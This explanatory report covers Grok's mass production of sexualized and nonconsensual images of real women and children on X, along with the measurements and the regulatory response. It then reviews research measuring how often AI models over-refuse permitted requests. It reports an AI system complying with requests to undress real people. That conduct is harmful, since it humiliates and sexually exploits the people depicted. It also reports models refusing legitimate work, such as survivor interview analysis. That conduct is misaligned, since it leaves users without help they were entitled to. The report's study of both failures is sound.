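Pornography on X was in an unofficial gray area until 2024, according to Confino's *Elon Musk turned Twitter into X—now he's turning X into XXX* (2024). Around the start of June 2024, X formally allowed it if it was "consensually produced and distributed" (Deseret News, 2024). Users had to label it and keep it out of profile photos and banners. X also banned content that promoted nonconsent or sexualized minors. The policy also covered AI-generated content, according to BetaNews' *Ex-Twitter X goes XXX with relaxation of adult content rules* (2024).

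The new policy changed little about what people could post, but it explicitly made consent the condition for posting it. That condition is easy to understand for a video made with performers, but less so for an AI-altered photograph, because the person in it may not know that the picture exists.

xAI went further with Grok itself. In July 2025 it added animated companions to the Grok app, including a flirtatious anime character called Ani. In August it introduced "Spicy Mode", which let users generate adult content on Grok's website, including full nudity. xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people, so on paper the setting was for invented ones.

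### Photographs altered in public replies

Grok also has an account on X. A user could tag it under someone else's photograph and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture as a public reply. Requests to undress people in photographs increased during December 2025. X introduced an image-editing feature on December 29, according to a report carried by Newswav. Two days later Elon Musk, who controls X and Grok's developer, posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini.

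In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting with it. The feature and the post came too close together to separate their effects.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95 percent were replies, and in 97.5 percent of those, the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. These figures include ordinary questions as well as image requests, but X could see whether a user was asking to alter an image from their own post or someone else's. Limiting edits to users' own posts would not have ensured consent, since people also post pictures of their friends, but it could have stopped many of the worst requests.

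### How many images, and of whom

Three groups estimated the scale of the problem, including the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit:

| Study | Images examined | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | January 1–7 | At least 41% were sexualized images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000, chosen at random | December 29 to about January 8 | 65% were sexualized, or 3 million in total |
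| Bouchaud | 20,000 | December 25 to January 1 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |

All three used AI models to sort the images. The New York Times team used one model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, according to Red Hot Cyber. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini and confirmed the proportions by checking 100 images by hand.

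CCDH's estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children, while the Times counted only women and aimed to be conservative. CCDH also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualized. This definition rightly covers pictures of women whom Grok put in bikinis against their will, but it could also cover ordinary beach pictures.

None of these totals is a count of nonconsensual images. An AFP report carried by LexisNexis notes that CCDH did not say how many of its images lacked consent. In a smaller study described by the Guardian, a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, nearly three-quarters of which were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors. The sample is too small to reliably estimate the number of victims from CCDH's 3 million images, but it suggests that such requests were common.

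The figures for children are less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and misjudged ages could widen it in either direction. CCDH counted about 9,900 cartoon images of children separately.

Bouchaud reported that 2 percent of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but many of those images were not sexualized. A manual check found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them very young. Those 30 images make up 0.15 percent of the sample, less than a third of CCDH's rate. Most of Bouchaud's images predate the surge, so the two rates need not match. If the lower rate held throughout the period CCDH studied, it would still mean about 7,000 images.

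### Two restrictions on X and a gap outside it

Around January 8, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that verified users had made 22 percent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterward. AI Forensics objected that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability."

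On January 14, X announced a broader block that would stop anyone, including subscribers, from using Grok's account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis." This went beyond xAI's older ban on pornographic depictions, which might not have covered bikini pictures.

AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to below 10 percent by January 13–14. Most of this decline had happened by the time X announced the second restriction. Charging for the feature could explain why there were fewer images, but it doesn't easily explain why a much smaller share of them were revealing. X had probably begun to change its filters before it announced the change.

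After the announcement, the Times found that Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. X was also slow to remove images Grok had already posted. On January 15, 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still up, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

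The larger gap was outside X, because the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. AI Forensics reported on January 20 that Grok could still sexualize pictures of individuals. The group had also analyzed 2,000 user conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity. Some depicted politicians and people who appeared to be minors, and the group reported these to the French authorities.

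Researchers could count the images on X because Grok posted them publicly. They had no comparable count for the app and website, so they could not tell how many users blocked on X kept making images there. A fall in images on X is therefore a poor measure of how much abuse stopped, just as a fall in Pornhub's traffic was a poor measure of how much viewing stopped.

In June 2026, Wired still found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some may have been made before the restrictions, so the finding is stronger evidence of poor removal than of continued generation.

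### Blocks within days, investigations without an end

Governments reacted while the images were still spreading. French authorities opened an investigation on January 2. By January 6, the European Commission had denounced Grok and Britain's technology minister had demanded urgent action (Fortune, 2026). India ordered X to remove unlawful content and review Grok's technology and governance, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok by January 12. California's attorney general began investigating xAI on January 14, the day X announced its broader block.

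The order of events suggests that official pressure drove the second restriction, though bad publicity and victims' complaints were also growing. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) records that some countries later lifted their bans because of the new safety measures. A national ban gave xAI an immediate reason to act, whereas the formal investigations have taken far longer.

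Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened its case on January 12. In February it found that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert, and planned an audit of X and of Grok on X. British law treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other post, but it doesn't cover every standalone chatbot, as the law firm Katten explains.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October, with no finding on whether X had broken the law. Ofcom had discovered that accounts without proof of age could sometimes access pornography on X. After X fixed the fault, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to make payment providers and advertisers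 withdraw.

On January 26, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission had not reached a decision by December 3, when Vergnolle criticized X's three annual risk reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). None of the reports mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item." Vergnolle also cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

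### What xAI says

X responded to the first wave of criticism by blaming users. Musk wrote on January 3 that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In July, xAI sued a man who it said had used Grok to generate sexualized images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

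The company is a defendant in several cases. Three teenagers from Tennessee have sued. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* on plaintiffs who allege that Grok made naked images from their childhood photographs. In late November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that both states accuse the company of misleading consumers about safety and deliberately giving Grok weak safeguards to attract users.

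X replied that sexual content involving minors was "abhorrent" and that protecting children was "non-negotiable." It said the people who tried to make such material with Grok Imagine, its image generator, had deliberately broken the rules and worked hard to get around its safeguards. It also said that it had promptly tightened those safeguards and that they were designed to refuse explicit images of minors or real people.

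AI Forensics found that users did not need to get around any safeguards to obtain the images on X in December, because Grok produced them in response to simple, direct requests. Some users may well have done what X describes, but X's defense concerns explicit images from Grok Imagine, so it does not account for the bikini pictures that Grok's account posted in public.

The company also wants the authorities to prosecute offenders. But the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children has said that more than 90 percent of the company's reports of AI-generated abuse material lack the information needed to be useful.

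### Consent depends on there being someone to ask

When Grok alters a woman's photograph, her friends, employer or children may see the result, and some may believe it is real. Labeling the picture as fake doesn't give her back control over how others see her body. A short story about two invented adults, however explicit, has no such victim.

Lawmakers increasingly base their rules on this difference. In England and Wales, it is now an offense to intentionally create an intimate image of another person without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent (Bailie, 2026, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*). The European Union's ban on "nudification" systems took effect on December 2, 2026. For adults, it covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent, according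 to the conditions quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Breaking the ban can cost a company €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU ban does not apply to an explicit story about invented adults. It may not apply to many of the pictures that caused the scandal either, because a bikini usually covers the body parts the ban mentions. AI Forensics argues that the law should cover more than explicit images, and gives the example of using AI to remove a Muslim woman's hijab.

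A content rule based on how explicit something is will therefore give very different results from one based on consent:

| Content | Rule against explicit material | Rule against nonconsensual material |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit story about invented adults | Blocks it | Allows it |
| Explicit picture of an adult who agreed to it | Blocks it | Allows it |
| Real woman put in a bikini without her consent | May allow it | Blocks it |
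| Explicit picture of a real adult without consent | Blocks it | Blocks it |

Treating sexual content as one category makes two mistakes more likely. A developer that responded to the Grok scandal by banning everything sexual would block much harmless fiction and could still miss the content in the third row, while one that allowed everything sexual for adults would permit the content in the fourth. Sexual content involving children needs its own absolute rule because children cannot consent, and some developers extend that rule to fiction for other reasons.

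Rules about consent are harder to enforce than rules about explicitness, which is one reason Meta removes sexual imagery by default. A developer can avoid having to judge consent by refusing to make any uploaded photograph of a person more revealing. That would inconvenience a few people, such as someone editing their own holiday pictures, but it would not affect written fiction.

The line between real and invented people is less clear in realistic pictures made without an uploaded photograph, because an "invented" face may closely resemble a real one. Text can also harm real people. An explicit story about a named classmate can humiliate her, and the EU ban, which covers images, video, audio and "similar material", probably does not apply to it. Rules for written erotica therefore still need to distinguish real people from fictional characters, though most stories are not about real people.

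Even a well-designed rule at a large developer leaves out much of the problem. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for members of the European Parliament and found deepfake pornography linked to 50 members, 46 of them women. They concluded that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU the day after its ban began (NewsIreland.EU, 2026, *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online*). The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps from spreading (Benton, 2026, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*).

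## Over-refusal and user migration measured in AI systems

Grok's scandal began when it complied with requests it should have refused. Unnecessary refusals attract less attention, because users who get one usually give up or ask elsewhere. Researchers can measure over-refusal by sending models safe requests and counting the refusals, but it is harder to find out where dissatisfied users go.

### Two rates that belong together

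The over-refusal rate is the share of permitted requests that a model refuses:

over-refusal rate = permitted requests refused / permitted requests made.

"Permitted" here means permitted by the developer's own rules. The Model Spec calls for answering factual questions about sex, so if 1,000 people ask ChatGPT such questions and it refuses 20 of them, its over-refusal rate is 2 percent. If another 1,000 ask for an explicit scene without any context that would justify one, and ChatGPT declines every time, the rate doesn't change, because ChatGPT is following a rule that those people disagree with.

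A model that answers everything has an over-refusal rate of zero, so the rate means little without the share of harmful requests the model answers. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) combines the two measures in a score called Youden's J, which is roughly the share of risky requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. A model that can't tell risky requests from harmless ones scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1.

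Nineteen models received the same 141 biology prompts in May 2026, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Someone choosing the model that refused most or least would therefore not have picked the one with the best score.

### Old tests and newer models

XSTest, the first dedicated test of over-refusal, dates from 2023. It has 250 handwritten prompts that are safe but look dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts. It tested 32 models and found that the safer ones tended to over-refuse more, according to Weidener and colleagues' summary.

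Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran XSTest and a difficult part of OR-Bench on six models in August 2026, along with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests:

| Share of prompts refused | XSTest (safe) | OR-Bench-Hard (safe) | HarmBench (harmful) | HarmBench minus OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 98.4% | 66 points |
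| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 94.2% | 68 points |
| Claude Opus 5, including filter blocks | 1.6% | 23.6% | 94.3% | 71 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 91.6% | 72 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 71.2% | 61 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 82.2% | 75 points |

XSTest is now too easy to tell these models apart. On the harder tests, models that refused more harmful prompts usually refused more safe ones too. But Gemini 3 Flash did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both, so the trade-off isn't fixed. (The table leaves out some prompts that OpenAI's filters blocked for Sol, which may make it look more permissive than it was.)

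A separate filter accounted for about three-quarters of Opus 5's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard. On HarmBench, the model refused 60 percent of the prompts in writing, and the filter blocked another 35 percent. A test that counted only written refusals would make Opus 5 look less restrictive and less safe than it is for users.

Filters can also cause most of the refusals on a harmless task. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models simulate environments, such as computer programs and games, in text. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41 percent of the items, and all but three of the 675 refusals cited restrictions on cyber content. Claude Fable 5 refused 80 percent, while its successor, Fable 5.1, refused 41 percent. Over-refusal can therefore change greatly between versions of a model, and much of it is now unrelated to sex or self-harm.

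Developers' own tests can give very different results. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 refused 0.09 percent of benign requests sent without special instructions, compared with Jordan's 23.6 percent on OR-Bench-Hard. Both figures can be right because OR-Bench-Hard collects prompts that are difficult for models, while Anthropic's set covers sensitive but appropriate requests in 16 policy areas. Anthropic also counts cases where the model declined, which may exclude requests blocked by filters. An over-refusal rate measured on one set of prompts therefore can't be applied to everything users ask.

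Repeating a refused prompt rarely helps. Jordan repeated the safe prompts that each model had refused, and only 2 to 15 percent of them got a mix of answers and refusals. Under a looser count, the share was 22 to 35 percent.

### Self-harm has the clearest figures

Anthropic divides its single-message tests on suicide and self-harm into requests with clear risk, benign requests such as questions about prevention research, and ambiguous ones, which include fiction and indirect expressions of distress. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without special instructions, the model refused none of the benign requests and responded safely to 99.3 percent of the risky ones. With the standard instructions for the Claude app, it refused 0.45 percent of the benign requests and responded safely to all of the risky ones. It refused no benign requests about disordered eating in either setting.

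Longer conversations were much harder for Fable 5.1. It behaved appropriately throughout only 60 percent of test conversations about suicide and self-harm without the app's instructions, compared with 94 percent with them. These figures are uncertain by about 14 and 7 percentage points, respectively, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. The instructions appear to make the model much safer while increasing refusals only slightly.

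These low refusal rates are a good result for over-refusal, but they come from single messages, so they don't show how often Claude withdraws from someone who has been talking about their distress for an hour. They also cover only clearly benign requests. A novelist's request about a character who self-harms may fall into the ambiguous group, where it is harder to say which refusals are mistakes.

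### Survivors, reproductive health and LGBTQ topics

The closest evidence on survivors comes from *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), in which researchers asked language models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. The models refused an average of 44 percent of the requests, even though they were told the requests came from researchers. They most often objected that the descriptions of violence were too graphic. They also often refused passages about sexual activity, a central subject of the original interviews.

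A survivor of sexual violence who wants help writing a statement is in a different position from a researcher analyzing transcripts, so the 44 percent figure can't be assumed to apply to survivors. But the result shows that models can reject an account of abuse because of the details that make it important, much as LiveJournal suspended survivors for naming what had happened to them.

The evidence on reproductive health is weaker. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused to answer an abortion survey on behalf of 8 to 10 percent of 627 invented people. It refused in some cases on the grounds that it could not condone abortion, and in others on the grounds that the survey's answer options stigmatized people who had had one. This result is a poor guide to how a current chatbot responds to someone who needs contraceptive advice, because the model is small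 and old and was simulating survey answers.

*LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) found that refusals depended more on the type of prompt than on which group it named. But the prompts asked how society views each group, and refusing to repeat stereotypes may be justified. The study therefore can't show whether chatbots are more likely to refuse a gay teenager who asks about safe sex than a straight one. Researchers could test this by sending current chatbots the same health questions and changing only the user's stated orientation or gender.

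### What changing one word does to a classifier

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services that other companies use to detect hate speech. The researchers replaced the terms for minority groups in a set of sentences with terms for majority groups and compared the scores. In harmless sentences, terms for LGBTQ people raised the hate score the most across the services, although the size of the effect varied. "Gay" was among the words that contributed most to false positives at four of the five services.

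The researchers also measured overall errors between March and July 2024. Civil Comments contains long online comments, while ToxiGen contains hateful statements that mostly avoid slurs:

| Service | Civil Comments: harmless text flagged | Civil Comments: hateful text missed | ToxiGen: harmless text flagged | ToxiGen: hateful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
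| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective (owned by Google's parent company) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful statements in ToxiGen. Google's service made the opposite error on Civil Comments, flagging more than half of the harmless comments along with nearly all the hateful ones. On ToxiGen, it flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although 200 of the 400 were harmless.

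Half the text in each dataset was hateful, a far higher share than on a normal platform, so a larger proportion of flags would be wrong in ordinary use. The companies may have improved their services since 2024. The audit covered hate speech and did not measure error rates for filters that look for sexual content.

Error rates also don't measure disagreement with the rule itself. For *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants examined an imagined classifier for "sexually explicit" images and thought the most important decision was who defined the term. If a company's definition treats two men kissing as explicit, a classifier that removes the picture makes no error by the company's measure. Four people can't show how common this is, but their objection applies to every over-refusal rate based on a developer's own rules.

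### The same sexual request at different companies

In *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?*, Lai (2025) sent four models 20 requests to play the user's girlfriend, ranging from watching a sunset to graphic sex. In April and May 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20. GPT-4o wrote the romantic scenes and steered away from explicit ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote more explicit material than GPT-4o but refused the most graphic requests. DeepSeek-V3 was inconsistent, sometimes promising to stay respectful and then describing foreplay. Claude and GPT-4o declined one mildly suggestive prompt, while the responses from Gemini and DeepSeek received the highest score for sexual content.

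Companies clearly differed, but Lai's study doesn't measure over-refusal, because it compares the models with one another and not with their developers' rules. The DeepSeek results also need caution, because Lai quotes its reply to one prompt as an example of explicit engagement but scores the same reply as a polite refusal. All four models now have successors. A request for a virtual girlfriend is also different from a request for a chapter of a novel.

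Small differences between models may be due to chance. *Gender and content bias in Large Language Models* (2025) described Gemini 2.0 Flash as slightly more lenient than ChatGPT-4o, partly because it accepted one explicit prompt in 26.67 percent of trials, compared with 23.33 percent for ChatGPT-4o. Those percentages match 8 and 7 acceptances out of 30, a difference of one reply.

OpenAI's published scores measure how well its models avoid harmful output. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Instant passed 94 percent of its tests on disallowed sexual content, and the later GPT-5.5 Instant passed 81 percent. On sexual content involving minors, the score fell from 91 to 81 percent. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was adding a safeguard outside the model, intended to prevent graphic erotic content, when running GPT-5.6 Sol.

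The falling scores could mean that the models had become more willing to write all kinds of sexual material, including what the rules allow. If so, romance novelists may have met fewer mistaken refusals before the extra safeguard arrived, and more afterward. Testing this would require an over-refusal rate for adult fiction, which is hard to find for any current model. This is the most important gap in the evidence for predicting the effects of a rule on AI erotica.

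### Training a model to answer in part

Developers have another option besides answering or refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a limited answer that leaves out the unsafe detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. It then practices, and each reply earns a reward:

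reward = helpfulness × safety.

The helpfulness and safety scores both run from 0 to 1. To use invented scores for the request for a steamy story on a train, an explicit version might get 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A story that keeps the tension but leaves out the sex might get 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7, so training favors it.

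The researchers trained two otherwise matching models, one to refuse and one to give safe partial answers. Both models answered 2,000 real prompts about illicit behavior, and human reviewers found the partial-answer model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusing model more helpful in 30 percent. The reviewers rated 90 percent of the partial-answer model's replies safe, compared with 87 percent for the refusing model. On a wider set of about 9,000 prompts, some of them erotic, automated graders rated the partial-answer model more helpful and at least as safe in most categories. One exception was malicious requests about illicit behavior, where it was slightly less safe.

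This is good evidence that the method reduces unhelpful refusals, although OpenAI was testing its own work and the human reviews did not cover erotica. A general explanation may be enough for a student who asks about a dangerous chemical, but a romance novelist who asks for a love scene may get nothing useful from one that leaves out the sex.

Partial answers also make over-refusal harder to count. If the context justifies an explicit scene but the model writes a mild one, a yes-or-no test records no refusal. Weidener and colleagues found that 9 of 18 leading models hedged but still helped with the study's riskiest biology prompts. A yes-or-no test would also miss that hedging. So a developer could lower its over-refusal rate without giving writers any more of what its rules allow.

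Some researchers keep the refusal but improve its wording. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to add explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests are refused. This may make refusals less frustrating, but the model would still refuse requests it should have answered.

### Roleplay on open-weight models

People who want fewer restrictions can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied 100 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that passed through OpenRouter, a service offering access to hundreds of models. Roleplay accounted for about 52 percent of the tokens processed by open-weight models, and programming for 15 to 20 percent.

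That is strong evidence of demand for roleplay, but it does not measure sexual conversation, because the category combines adult content with role-playing games and other creative dialogue. The researchers could not read the conversations and relied on software that labeled about 0.25 percent of prompts, from customers who had agreed to share data. Tokens also measure the amount of text, so one person with a very long story can outweigh dozens who ask short questions.

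In May 2025, proprietary models, which people can use only through a company's service, handled about 70 percent of roleplay on OpenRouter. By late 2025 their share had fallen to 42 percent, while the share of open-weight models from outside China had risen from 22 to 43 percent.

Those figures are consistent with a large migration or with none. If proprietary models processed 70 units of roleplay in both May and November, while total roleplay grew from 100 units to 167, their share would fall from 70 to 42 percent. Every existing user could have stayed, with all the growth coming from new users.

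The study doesn't connect the shift to a rule change. It suggests that open-weight models attract roleplay partly because they have fewer content filters, but those models are also often cheaper, and several good ones came out that year. The shift had sped up by the end of October 2025, the month OpenAI made ChatGPT's default model more careful with people in distress. But OpenRouter's customers were not using ChatGPT, so the timing is weak evidence of a link.

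Data on companion apps and sexual questions also show demand. Lai cites research on SnehAI, an Indian chatbot for young people's sexual and reproductive health, in which nearly half of users' messages were deeply personal questions on those subjects. This is unsurprising, since the chatbot was built to answer them. The popularity of erotic stories in AI Dungeon is better evidence of what people do with a general storytelling tool, though that evidence is old.

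The clearest link between an AI rule and movement to another platform comes from Civitai, where users uploaded some banned image models to Hugging Face. The AI Dungeon case gives no migration rate to apply to chatbots because it lacks a count of the players who left. The Pornhub studies offer a rough comparison from a different kind of service, with about half of the viewing that left restricted sites going to competitors.

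A good study of chatbot migration would track the same people across several services before and after a rule change, and compare them with a group the change didn't affect. OpenRouter may be able to do part of this, because its customers can switch models without leaving the service. It could check whether customers who used a model for roleplay switched to another after the developer tightened its rules, while those who used it for programming stayed.

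### Copies a developer cannot recall

A downloaded model is a set of files containing weights, the numbers that determine its replies. It can run on the user's computer without contacting its developer. The developer can publish a stricter version, change the license or remove the official download, but none of this alters the copies people already have. Users can also train a copy further to make it refuse less. A developer that regrets releasing a permissive open-weight model therefore can't reverse its decision the way OpenAI can by changing a system message.

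This applies only to copies that people control. Someone who uses an open-weight model through OpenRouter or a companion app still depends on a company that can drop the model, add a filter or lose its payment processor. Aubakirova and colleagues could not observe models running on private computers, so their figures exclude the use that is hardest to restrict.

Running a large model at home takes expensive hardware and some technical skill, which probably keeps many people on mainstream products. Those products also tend to be more capable and easier to use, and people can have years of conversations stored in them. Proprietary models processed an average of about 70 percent of all text on OpenRouter in the year to November 2025, even though its customers can switch easily. The figures don't show how much each of these plausible reasons for staying matters to people who want sexual content.

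Many of these people may not have to choose between ChatGPT and a downloaded model, because they can use ChatGPT for work and the other for erotica. OpenAI would then lose some conversations but no subscribers, and if it looked only at cancellations, it would conclude that the rule had driven nobody away.
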